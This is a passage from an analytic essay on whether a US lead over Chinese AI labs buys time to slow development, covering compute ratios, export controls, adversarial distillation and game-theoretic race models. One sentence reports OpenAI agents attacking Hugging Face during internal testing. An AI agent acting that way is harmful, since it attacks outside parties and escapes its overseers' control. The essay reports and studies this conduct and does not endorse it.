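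If a US company with a seven-month lead slows to half speed, its lead lasts 14 months, assuming the follower moves as fast as the company did before slowing. If the follower can manage only 1/1.9, or 53 per cent, of that pace, the company can slow to 53 per cent of full speed and keep its lead indefinitely.

But the US lead has stayed the same in months, which means Chinese companies have kept up with the US pace rather than moving at 53 per cent of it. Parrack's estimate can still be right, because it compares companies with equally capable models, whereas Chinese companies have been following and can copy what has already worked. Their pace does mean that 29 per cent may not be enough. If Chinese companies somehow kept it up while a US company worked with 29 per cent of its compute for a year, the US company would lose 12 × (1 − 0.53) ≈ 5.7 months, leaving about 1.3 months of a seven-month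 lead.

The exponent is also uncertain. With a lower one, compute matters less to the speed of research, which helps the case for pacing in one way and hurts it in another:

| Exponent α | Speed advantage from 3.5 times the compute | Months of lead lost in a year at 29% of compute, if China keeps the old US pace | Months at full compute to make up six months of Chinese progress |
|---|---|---|---|
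| 0.51 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 21 |

If the exponent is low, a US company loses little by moving chips to safety work. ChinaTalk similarly argues that each step up in capability requires multiplying the amount of compute, so companies that gave up a large share of theirs would fall behind less than one might expect. But a company that did fall behind would need much longer to recover. The last column is also optimistic, because it assumes that Chinese companies get no help from copying.

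Nobody has settled how large the exponent is. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties AI progress to compute growth by assuming that compute, not researchers' labour, is the main bottleneck. The paper defends this assumption as plausible and says it keeps the model simple, and an appendix tries adding human researchers. If good ideas from people are the bottleneck, extra chips help less and the exponent is low. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI improves, because AI systems that do research run on chips. The exponent would then be highest during recursive self-improvement, which is also when advocates most want to slow down.

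Parrack also argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run nine times as many AI workers, enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. He considers nine a minimum. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the US has 9. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. That assumes the US as a whole spends only as much compute on research as China does. If four US companies each used that much, the ratio would still be 14 to 1. Having more AI workers helps most with work that many copies can divide, such as checking software for flaws. It helps less against an attack that needs only one flaw that all the defenders missed.

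Parrack also doubts that pacing would slow companies much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. This is plausible for a mild slowdown, but a company that slowed by half a year would have to avoid an unusual number of setbacks to make up the time. His point about security is stronger. China could take much of the US lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, and he thinks US companies are not on track to stop a state from doing so. A slowdown would give them time to improve their security. China would also still have to run any stolen weights on its own supply of chips.

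### If China pooled its chips

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the US could not. By his ratio, a US company has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If that counterpart holds a fifth of China's compute, the US company has 70 per cent as much compute as all of China. A Chinese national project with every chip in the country would then have 1.4 times as much as the US company and, by the square-root rule, would do research about 1.2 times as fast.

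A project with half of China's chips would have 71 per cent as much compute as the US company. Parrack writes that each leading US company could match such a project with a small fraction of its own compute. Given a ratio of 3.5 to 1, that seems possible only if a single Chinese company already holds most of the country's chips.

China would have trouble using all its chips for one project, since the same chips serve hundreds of millions of users. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes Chinese AI as a set of fiercely competitive businesses rather than a single state-directed effort. That competition makes the companies less likely to pool their chips under present conditions, but the government might override them if it thought the race was close to being decided.

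Chinese companies may also find it harder to keep up by pooling their chips as training runs grow. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and a comparable effort could take millions by 2030. Heim estimates that Huawei obtained chips equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100s from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, through a Chinese proxy company. That is enough for some very large projects now, but a pooled project would need many more chips by the end of the decade. Chinese chips are also less powerful, so matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs.

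The US could pool its chips too, and with a national lead of 9 to 1 it would easily have the larger project. But Amodei concedes that some coordination between US companies would need government support. Without it, the US might have far more chips than China but no single project as large as China's.

### What safety laws would cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, converts compute into time differently. He equates a tenfold national advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, or half a generation to one generation of models, counting the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as one generation. He compares this with the cost of safety laws.

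Alexander considers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. They mostly require the biggest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, do similar tests on public models. Alexander guesses that METR spends about $5 million a year and Apollo about $15 million, and he allows $25 million for OpenAI to do the same. He expects OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so the tests would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training.

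People at AI companies told him that the cost would come mainly from staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, about 1 per cent of training costs. He adds another 1 per cent for demands that might come next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The US could then train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

If each tenfold step in compute is worth 12 to 24 months, a fall in the ratio from *R*<sub>0</sub> to *R*<sub>1</sub> costs

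(12 to 24 months) × log<sub>10</sub>(*R*<sub>0</sub>/*R*<sub>1</sub>).

If the US advantage in computing power fell from 10 times China's to 9.8 times, the US would lose three to six days of its lead. Alexander allows that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such measures might accumulate. Ten measures that each raised costs by 10 per cent would use up 5 to 10 months, about as much as the whole measured lead. Halving the compute in US training runs would use up about 4 to 7 months. His conclusion therefore holds for the laws he discusses, but it doesn't extend to a serious slowdown.

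His conversion probably also overstates how much time a compute lead provides. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months rather than one to two years, and IFP's calculation, which converts a 16-fold compute ratio into about 13 months, implies about 11 months for a tenfold one. Under a smaller conversion, the laws would take even less time off the US lead, but the compute advantage would also amount to a shorter lead.

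Alexander uses the same comparison against people who oppose safety laws because of China but support selling it chips. If direct sales cut the US advantage from tenfold to twofold, the formula gives a loss of 8 to 17 months, about 160 times the loss from either audits or whistleblower rules, if each cost 1 per cent. But the twofold ratio describes new chips, so the loss would build up over several years. Suppose the US has ten units of compute, China has one, and the US adds ten more in a year. If China adds five, the ratio of their total compute falls to 3.3. If China adds a thirty-first of what the US adds, the ratio rises to about 15.

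### Export controls as a way to enlarge the buffer

Export controls could therefore change the lead far more than the safety laws would. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the US lead "to buy more time to manage risks", though they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm.

Anthropic makes the most ambitious claim for such measures. Its *2028* paper, published in May 2026, says that the US and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. To get it, they would have to stop Chinese developers both from evading the chip controls and from distilling US models. The paper describes two possible versions of 2028:

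- In one, the US has done both. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the US models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.
- In the other, the US has left the gaps open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China may gain more from them by adopting AI faster.

With a lead of 12 to 24 months, the US could stop for six months and still be 6 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic gives no calculation for this range, though it matches Alexander's conversion of a tenfold advantage. Anthropic attributes the lead to both measures together, so chip controls alone might produce a smaller one. The company would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips and could not learn from its models.

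The argument that more compute produces a lasting lead is still reasonable. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, and so find more ways to use chips efficiently. If so, Chinese developers cannot make up for a shortage of chips through cleverness alone, although Brookings suggested they might. Alexander agrees with the argument, and says that Chinese models are no more efficient with compute than American ones. Anthropic adds that executives at leading Chinese companies name chips as a main constraint. The Cipher Brief objects that the US lead has fallen to two or three months despite export controls, but independent tests in 2026 found a lead of six to eight months.

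The export controls have had gaps from the start. The 2022 rules let Nvidia sell China slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800, which Heim credits with enabling DeepSeek's rise. In 2026, according to Anthropic, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alexander reports that the agency responsible for stopping such smuggling has about $50 million a year for its work on chips.

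Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US law allows this because it controls chip sales but not remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would extend the controls to remote access, but by May the Senate had not passed it.

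Washington may also choose to sell the chips. American Compass' *Trump's Reversal on AI Chips Is a Historic Blunder* argues that the Trump administration is putting the US lead in total compute at risk for short-term profit. But permission to sell does not guarantee deliveries. A reader's comment on the Asia Society's website claims that Beijing told ten Chinese companies to hold off buying Nvidia's H200 chips after the US had cleared the sales, and that none had arrived, though a reader's comment is thin evidence.

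### How long chips take to matter

Tighter controls would take time to widen the lead. Chinese companies would keep the chips they already have, and Heim reports that after word of the December 2024 restrictions leaked in July 2024, they stockpiled enough high-speed memory to last several years. New chips also have to be installed in data centres, and developers then need months to train models on them. A rule adopted in late 2026 would therefore mostly affect models from 2027 onward, perhaps too late for the swarm that Amodei fears.

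China's own chipmaking is also improving slowly. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period for recursive self-improvement will be 2027 and 2028, and that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will still be catching up then. If that is right, the US compute lead will probably last through the years when a slowdown matters most, unless the US erodes it by selling chips to China or failing to stop smuggling.

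A large compute lead helps more with staying ahead than with catching up. Parrack's figure of 1.9 applies when both sides have equally capable models. If the US slowed too much and China moved ahead during recursive self-improvement, Chinese companies would have fewer AI researchers but better ones. The US would then need more than the seven months in the table to make up a six-month deficit, and if Chinese progress sped up enough, the extra US chips might not close the gap at all.

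## Whether Chinese labs would slow down if US labs did

Subtracting all of *D* from the lead makes sense only if Chinese companies keep going at full speed while US companies slow down. Amodei assumes they would. But mtslive's *America First*, an essay on whether the US could slow AI down by itself, points out that some people who fear being overtaken also say that Chinese companies advance by copying US models. If Chinese companies depend heavily on this copying, a US slowdown would slow them too.

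Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly move faster than the boat but can't overtake it. ChinaTalk prefers to compare it to a cyclist, who meets less wind by riding close behind the leader, and uses "drafting" for all the ways a follower advances with less effort because a leader went first. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if the US slowed, not how large it is today.

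### How Chinese companies draft

The best-known way is distillation. A developer sends a more capable "teacher" model a large number of prompts, records the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute with China is over distilling someone else's model without permission, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls "adversarial distillation" (*Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). CNAS (2026) adds that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often.

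Distillation saves so much because the skills it copies take a lot of compute to produce. US companies have no better model to learn from, so they rely on reinforcement learning. According to Hindustan Times, this and related techniques now take more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that distils gets the successful solutions without having to generate all the failed attempts. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

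Followers also pay less for training material. US companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks for models to practise on. According to ChinaTalk, the sellers often offer the same products more widely and far more cheaply months later. A company that waits until the price has fallen to a tenth can get the same training and spend the savings elsewhere.

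Ideas spread as well, through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Knowing that something can be done helps other labs even without the details. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. A leader's work also shows which directions are worth pursuing. A source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

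Finally, spies can steal research secrets or trained weights. tilmanr and Schaeffer also count smuggled chips as help from the US. China does depend on foreign chips. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP figures that nearly a quarter of China's compute comes from remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. But China would still have those chips if a US company trained its next model more slowly, so they don't make China's pace depend on America's.

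### What US companies have disclosed

According to LawAI, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps with little supervision. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months. Alibaba accounted for over 151 million of those, according to 80,000 Hours.

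Anthropic was not the only company to report such campaigns. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate that April, also cited publications on distillation by OpenAI and Google. OpenAI later linked part of one extraction effort to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

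All the accusers sell models that compete with the Chinese ones. Even if their counts are right, the number of messages is a poor measure of how much anyone learned from them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February as very mixed. Much distillation uses a model to clean up and refine existing data, which several companies' models can do.

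### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has made the most careful attempt to estimate how many months distillation saves China. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the top US companies' 16-fold compute advantage. Based on how capabilities have historically grown with compute, it infers that the US should be about 13 months ahead. It then estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

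A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months:

lead from compute = 3.25 × log<sub>2</sub>(compute ratio).

Distillation therefore helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips (two doublings) would, which is the comparison 80,000 Hours uses.

IFP calibrated the second step partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1 into smaller models. These show that distillation can work very well, but DeepSeek was teaching small models with a much stronger model of its own, whose reasoning it could read in full. Moonshot and Alibaba have to improve large models that are already nearly as capable as the competitor's model they learn from. Applying DeepSeek's results to them takes a lot of extrapolation, and ChinaTalk itself calls the evidence scarce.

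The estimate does pass one check, since 13 months minus 6.5 leaves 6.5, which is close to the measured lead. But the check depends on the compute ratio. With Parrack's national ratio of 9 to 1, the same formula gives a lead of 10.3 months, and distillation would need to explain only about four of them. With his ratio of 3.5 to 1 between individual companies, the formula gives 5.9 months, which is shorter than the measured lead and would leave nothing for distillation to explain.

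ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than IFP's estimate of 6.5 months, which covers only distillation. It also adds two months to the measured lead, arguing that US companies hold back their best models for longer. A nine-month lead plus more than 6.5 months of help would put unaided Chinese companies over 15 months behind, more than ChinaTalk's headline figure of 13 or 14.

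Other estimates mostly agree that the help is large. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times, which puts the present gap at three to six months. In Scott Alexander's account of China's strategy on Astral Codex Ten, smuggled chips and stolen advances could keep the gap at one to two years instead of four to five, but that estimate covers a decade and includes the effect of the chips. Just after K3's release, the independent researcher Gavin Leech published a rough breakdown of where its capabilities came from. mtslive reproduces it as a reason to think that slower US progress would slow open models elsewhere, but doesn't know how confident Leech is in it. The essay suggests measuring how much of every Chinese release derives from US models that were already public.

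### How much of a US slowdown China would share

Let *k* be the share of the US slowdown that Chinese companies end up sharing. If the US gives up *D* months of progress, they lose *kD* months, and the remaining lead is

*L* − (1 − *k*)*D*.

With *k* = 0, this is the original subtraction. With *k* = 1, China slows exactly as much as the US and the lead never shrinks. For a seven-month lead and a six-month slowdown:

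| Share *k* | Remaining lead (months) | Longest slowdown before China draws level (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 − 6 = 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 7 − 0 = 7 | No limit |

So the buffer could be twice as long as the lead, or longer. IFP's finding that distillation closes half the gap doesn't imply *k* = 0.5 without an extra assumption, because IFP estimates how much help Chinese companies have had, while *k* depends on how much of that help they would lose.

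Suppose Chinese companies would be 13 months behind on their own, and drafting always halves that gap. If the US slows by six months, the gap without drafting falls from 13 months to seven, and the actual lead falls from 6.5 months to 3.5. The lead shrinks by only half of the US delay, so *k* is 0.5. But if drafting gives Chinese companies a fixed 6.5 months however close they get, they lose nothing when the US slows, and *k* is zero until they catch up. If they can only do what a US company did half a year earlier, *k* is one.

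The record since 2023 gives some support to a high *k*. US models improved much faster in 2025 than in 2023 and early 2024, yet the lead stayed at roughly the same number of months, so Chinese companies must have sped up too. This is what we would expect if US progress speeds up Chinese progress. But both countries may have sped up for the same reason, such as the spread of reinforcement learning, and no US slowdown has yet lasted long enough to show whether Chinese companies would also slow down.

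Even if China really can't advance without the US, it may slow down later than the US does. Suppose Chinese companies match every US model exactly seven months after it appears, and the US then stops for six months. The Chinese companies still have seven months of US models to match, so they continue at full speed throughout the stop and end it only one month's progress behind. A month later they run out of models to match and stall for six months, and the lead grows back to seven months. In this example *k* is zero when the stop ends and reaches one only seven months later. A government that measured the gap at the end of the stop would conclude that China had not slowed at all, and it would have to tolerate a very small lead for a while.

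### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

In December 2026 ChinaTalk applied this reasoning to two policies. It concluded that if the US limited inputs such as compute or automated research, it would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it, while longer release delays would probably preserve the actual lead and might even widen it. It therefore argued that the US could regulate without an agreement with China.

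ChinaTalk's argument about limits on inputs relies partly on diminishing returns to compute. By IFP's conversion, halving US companies' compute would take a one-time 3.25 months off their 13-month advantage, as long as their compute then kept growing as fast as before. If drafting still closed half the gap, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. Cutting US compute to a quarter would leave about 3.3 months. The effect of limiting the automation of AI research is harder to estimate this way, because IFP's conversion comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems now do a large part of it, forgoing them could shorten the lead by far more.

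Delaying releases reduces the US lead less than pausing development does, partly because US companies keep developing models. Chinese companies can distil only from models they can access, so ChinaTalk reasons that if US companies hold each model back for six more months, their Chinese rivals lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. Chinese engineers also can't use an unreleased American model to write code.

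Suppose that at first US companies release models as soon as they finish them, and that both the actual lead and the gap between released models are seven months. If they then delay every release by *D* months, the actual lead becomes *L* + *kD*, while the gap between released models becomes *L* − (1 − *k*)*D*. For a six-month delay:

| Share *k* | Actual lead after a development slowdown | Actual lead after a release delay | Gap between released models after a release delay |
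|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 13 | 7 |

A release delay also avoids the temporary dip that follows a stop in development. But the higher figures are probably too high, because *k* should be smaller for a release delay than for a slowdown. Gossip, job changes and espionage can carry knowledge out of a company before it releases anything. If spies copy the weights of an unreleased model, delaying its release doesn't keep it from them.

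A release delay protects the public from misuse of the new model. While the company holds it back, criminals can't use it to hack, and software makers with early access can fix the flaws it finds. If Chinese companies learn from released US models, the delay also postpones their open-weight versions, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

But delaying a release does not reduce the risks inside the company. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during the company's own testing, so a later release would not have prevented the attack. It also would not give alignment researchers more time before the next jump in capability. Amodei's main fear is a more capable swarm of this kind. To guard against that, the US would need to slow development itself, which would shrink its lead more than a release delay would.

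### Reasons to expect China to keep going

*k* may be well below one, because Chinese companies do much of their own research. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that examples from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a new model to reason, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing access to them would slow that progress substantially. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also says that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise innovations in Chinese papers. One is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text.

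People disagree about how much Moonshot relied on distillation to build K3. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluator Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Claude but that this is far from a full explanation of the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and he finds that it performs about as well as one would expect at that size. Moonshot needed a lot of compute to train a model that large, however much it learned from Claude.

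The two sources of progress also affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training, which refines how a model performs specific tasks. They therefore affect the smaller updates between flagship models. Flagships need large pretraining runs, which in China depend on access to chips. If he is right, a delay in US releases would soon slow China's smaller updates but would affect its next flagship much less.

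*k* may also fall as China gets closer. A Chinese company that has nearly caught up has little left to copy from US labs, so further US delay would barely slow it. It would then move at the speed of its own research, which might be slow but would not depend on the US. The comparison to a skier who can't overtake the boat is therefore a poor guide to a very long US slowdown. On IFP's figures, Chinese companies working alone would take about 13 months to reach the point where the US had stopped, and could then pass the US if it was still paused.

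Recursive self-improvement could push *k* in either direction. Researchers at Chinese companies told Hindustan Times that it may require sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have. But if a Chinese company managed to distil a model that could improve itself, AI Under Heaven argues, China would never need to copy the US again. ChinaTalk's evidence makes this a realistic concern. It finds that agentic coding is where China has learned most from the US and where it is closest to catching up. Because AI research is mostly software work, this seems to be the area that matters most for building the next model.

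*k* probably also differs between companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers distil because they lack good data, whereas large technology companies can get data from their own products. It noted that Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies, but Anthropic has since attributed the biggest distillation campaign it has identified to Alibaba. ByteDance fits the argument better. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result.

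The US lead is measured against the best Chinese company, so the company that depends least on American models may matter most. Suppose Moonshot is seven months behind the US with *k* = 0.8, meaning that 80% of a US delay carries over to it, and ByteDance is nine months behind with *k* = 0.2. After a six-month US slowdown, Moonshot would be 5.8 months behind and ByteDance only 4.2. An estimate based on Moonshot alone would overstate the remaining US lead by 1.6 months.

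### If US companies stop distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models harder to distil and say that their defences work well. Anthropic claims to have cut the data that distillers collect by at least 90 per cent, which may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, but it does not expect the effect to last. The Chinese government is unlikely to help stop distillation, since *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, defended it as legitimate in August.

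If the defences hold, the lead should grow and *k* should fall, because Chinese companies would have less help to lose. Take again the case in which drafting closes half of a 13-month distance. The lead starts at 6.5 months, and a six-month US slowdown reduces it to 3.5. Without drafting, the lead would start at 13 months and the same slowdown would reduce it to seven. The lead would be twice as large both before and after the slowdown, but each month of delay would also reduce it by twice as much. China would draw level after 13 months of US delay in either case, so stopping distillation would leave the US further ahead during a moderate slowdown but would not let it slow down for longer.

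Cutting off Chinese companies' access to Claude might even shorten the time available. The Chinese technology outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as telling his staff that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to truly surpass the US. If losing Claude pushed other Chinese companies to build up their own research, they might advance faster than IFP's figure of 13 months implies. They would probably fall further behind at first, and it would take a year or more to find out whether the US had gained from cutting them off.

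## Whether a closer race makes developers less careful

The buffer claim also depends on how developers behave. Bengio feared that closer competition after R1 would lead the superpowers to overlook safety. For the buffer claim to hold, a longer lead must also make a developer more careful. Several mathematical models of such races give conflicting results on this, and experimental evidence is scarce.

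### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

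Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. To win instead, the follower must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, and it then gets about *s* − Δ. Undercutting the leader pays if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

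*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the first row, a leader that tried a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the follower would get almost 0.2 by undercutting and only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 by accepting defeat. Halving the lead halves the leader's safety, which fits Bengio's worry, but halving enmity as well returns it to its original level.

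Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity matters in their derivation, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. How safely the US develops AI would then depend on how much China minds an American victory. If export controls widened the US lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raised China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the US safety level would stay at 0.5.

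The lead in this model, Δ, can be converted to months. One unit of Δ is the head start a team would gain by skipping all precautions. If that would save *S* months, a lead of *L* months is Δ = *L*/*S*, and the leader spends *sS* = *L*/*e* months on safety. With a seven-month lead and an enmity of 0.8, that is 8.75 months. The leader can spend more than its whole lead because the follower spends 1.75 months on safety too. But the follower is going to lose anyway, so cutting those 1.75 months would not make it worse off. If it did cut them, the leader could spend only seven months, the point at which *L* − *D* reaches zero.

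A short lead is enough if safety takes little time. If complete safety took three months, a seven-month lead would more than cover it. Armstrong and colleagues likewise find that the risk falls when a team gains little by skipping precautions, and they suggest steering research towards methods where this is the case. If Scott Alexander is right that current safety laws delay the US by only days, almost any lead is long enough to cover the delay.

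### What developers know about their rivals

The same paper compares teams that know everyone's capabilities with teams that know only their own, and with teams that know nobody's, including their own. It draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that capability matters more than risk-taking. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, µ = 1 | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
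|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Development is always safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it has a close rival cuts its precautions and a team that knows it is weak gambles. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Benchmarks and frequent releases have since given developers a much better idea of where they stand.

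Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, conclude that states usually run less risk when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. In their model, states that learn about each other's capabilities may find a wide gap and compete less, or find a narrow one and cut safety drastically to win. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

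R1 made the US lead look smaller. By the first formula, a US company that had believed its lead was 0.4 and now believed it was 0.2 would halve its safety, although nobody's capability had changed. By Amodei's estimate, the release dates also made DeepSeek look closer than it was. A company that thought its lead was four months when it was seven would spend five months on safety instead of 8.75. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes how a developer that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and so raise the risk.

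Independent tests can correct errors about the size of the US lead, as CAISI's did for DeepSeek V4. If US developers believed CAISI, they had less reason to hurry. So the effect of new information on safety depends on what developers already believed and whether the information is accurate.

### When the follower takes the risks

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and when capabilities are public the winner is always the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a race in which the follower can cause one too. Two countries gain knowledge of a dangerous military technology in three steps. In each period, a country can wait or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both countries.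 Waiting makes everyone safer, because a country that reaches the third step has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

In one example, a country that deploys the most powerful AI system it can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it deploys a system one step less advanced, the chance is 1 per cent. A follower on the first step can deploy only at the 11 per cent risk. If it caught up with the leader on the second step, it could deploy the same first-step system at a 1 per cent risk, so a tie can be safer than a gap.

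Whether it is depends on the follower's enmity, *e*, multiplied by the chance *q* that its inferior version ends the race:

- If *e* × *q* is high, the follower gambles while it is behind, and the gap is more dangerous than a tie.
- If *e* × *q* is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up, and the tie is more dangerous.
- If *e* × *q* is very low, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, and neither state of the race carries any risk.

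A desperate follower can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy early to win before the follower causes a disaster. In the paper's analogy, runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat, and runners far behind give up. Runners who are behind but could still win by cutting corners are the most tempted to do it.

China may be in that position now. Its best models are about seven months behind but still good enough for much economic and some military work, and its government has strong reasons to dislike an American victory. A wider US lead could make China more willing to gamble, though a much wider one might persuade it that gambling was useless. The authors' model doesn't measure the lead in months, so it doesn't show which effect the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would have. The authors caution against trying to manage the gap and think that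 reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, may be more effective.

The model also concerns the decision to deploy a weapon, and it assumes the speed of research is fixed. It is therefore more relevant to how a government might use AI than to how carefully a company would train it.

### How much of the haste comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates competition from two other reasons to hurry, using a model of three equally advanced companies. Each company decides how much of its compute to put into capability research. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the companies wipes out the value of all three.

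Each company has two reasons to hurry besides the prize. It prefers to be paid sooner, and it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, a problem Gan calls the hazard externality. Hazard, *H*, is accumulated danger, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. A company in the race accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers *H* by at least 0.083. The contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of this, the externality for 0.005 and impatience for 0.0025.

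Gan then follows the companies from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. When they race, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, it would take 69 months and carry a 6 per cent chance.

Without the contest, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 per cent. That is 63 of the 69 points that a common rule would remove, or 91 per cent. The contest's share is smaller if the companies first have to bear all the danger from their own speed. The chance would then fall to 33 per cent, and the contest would explain the remaining 27 points, or 39 per cent. The two causes reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the danger can be tempted by a prize a third as large. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the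 contest explains 65 per cent of the difference, or 44 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75.

These percentages are not evidence about real companies. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, and chooses the strength of the contest that makes them do so. The calculation does show that a one-year head start would have to multiply a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5 for companies to race that fast.

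Gan's companies start level, but the same contest can be worked out for a leader and a follower. For a developer whose chance of winning is *p*, arriving a month earlier raises its expected payoff by a proportion of

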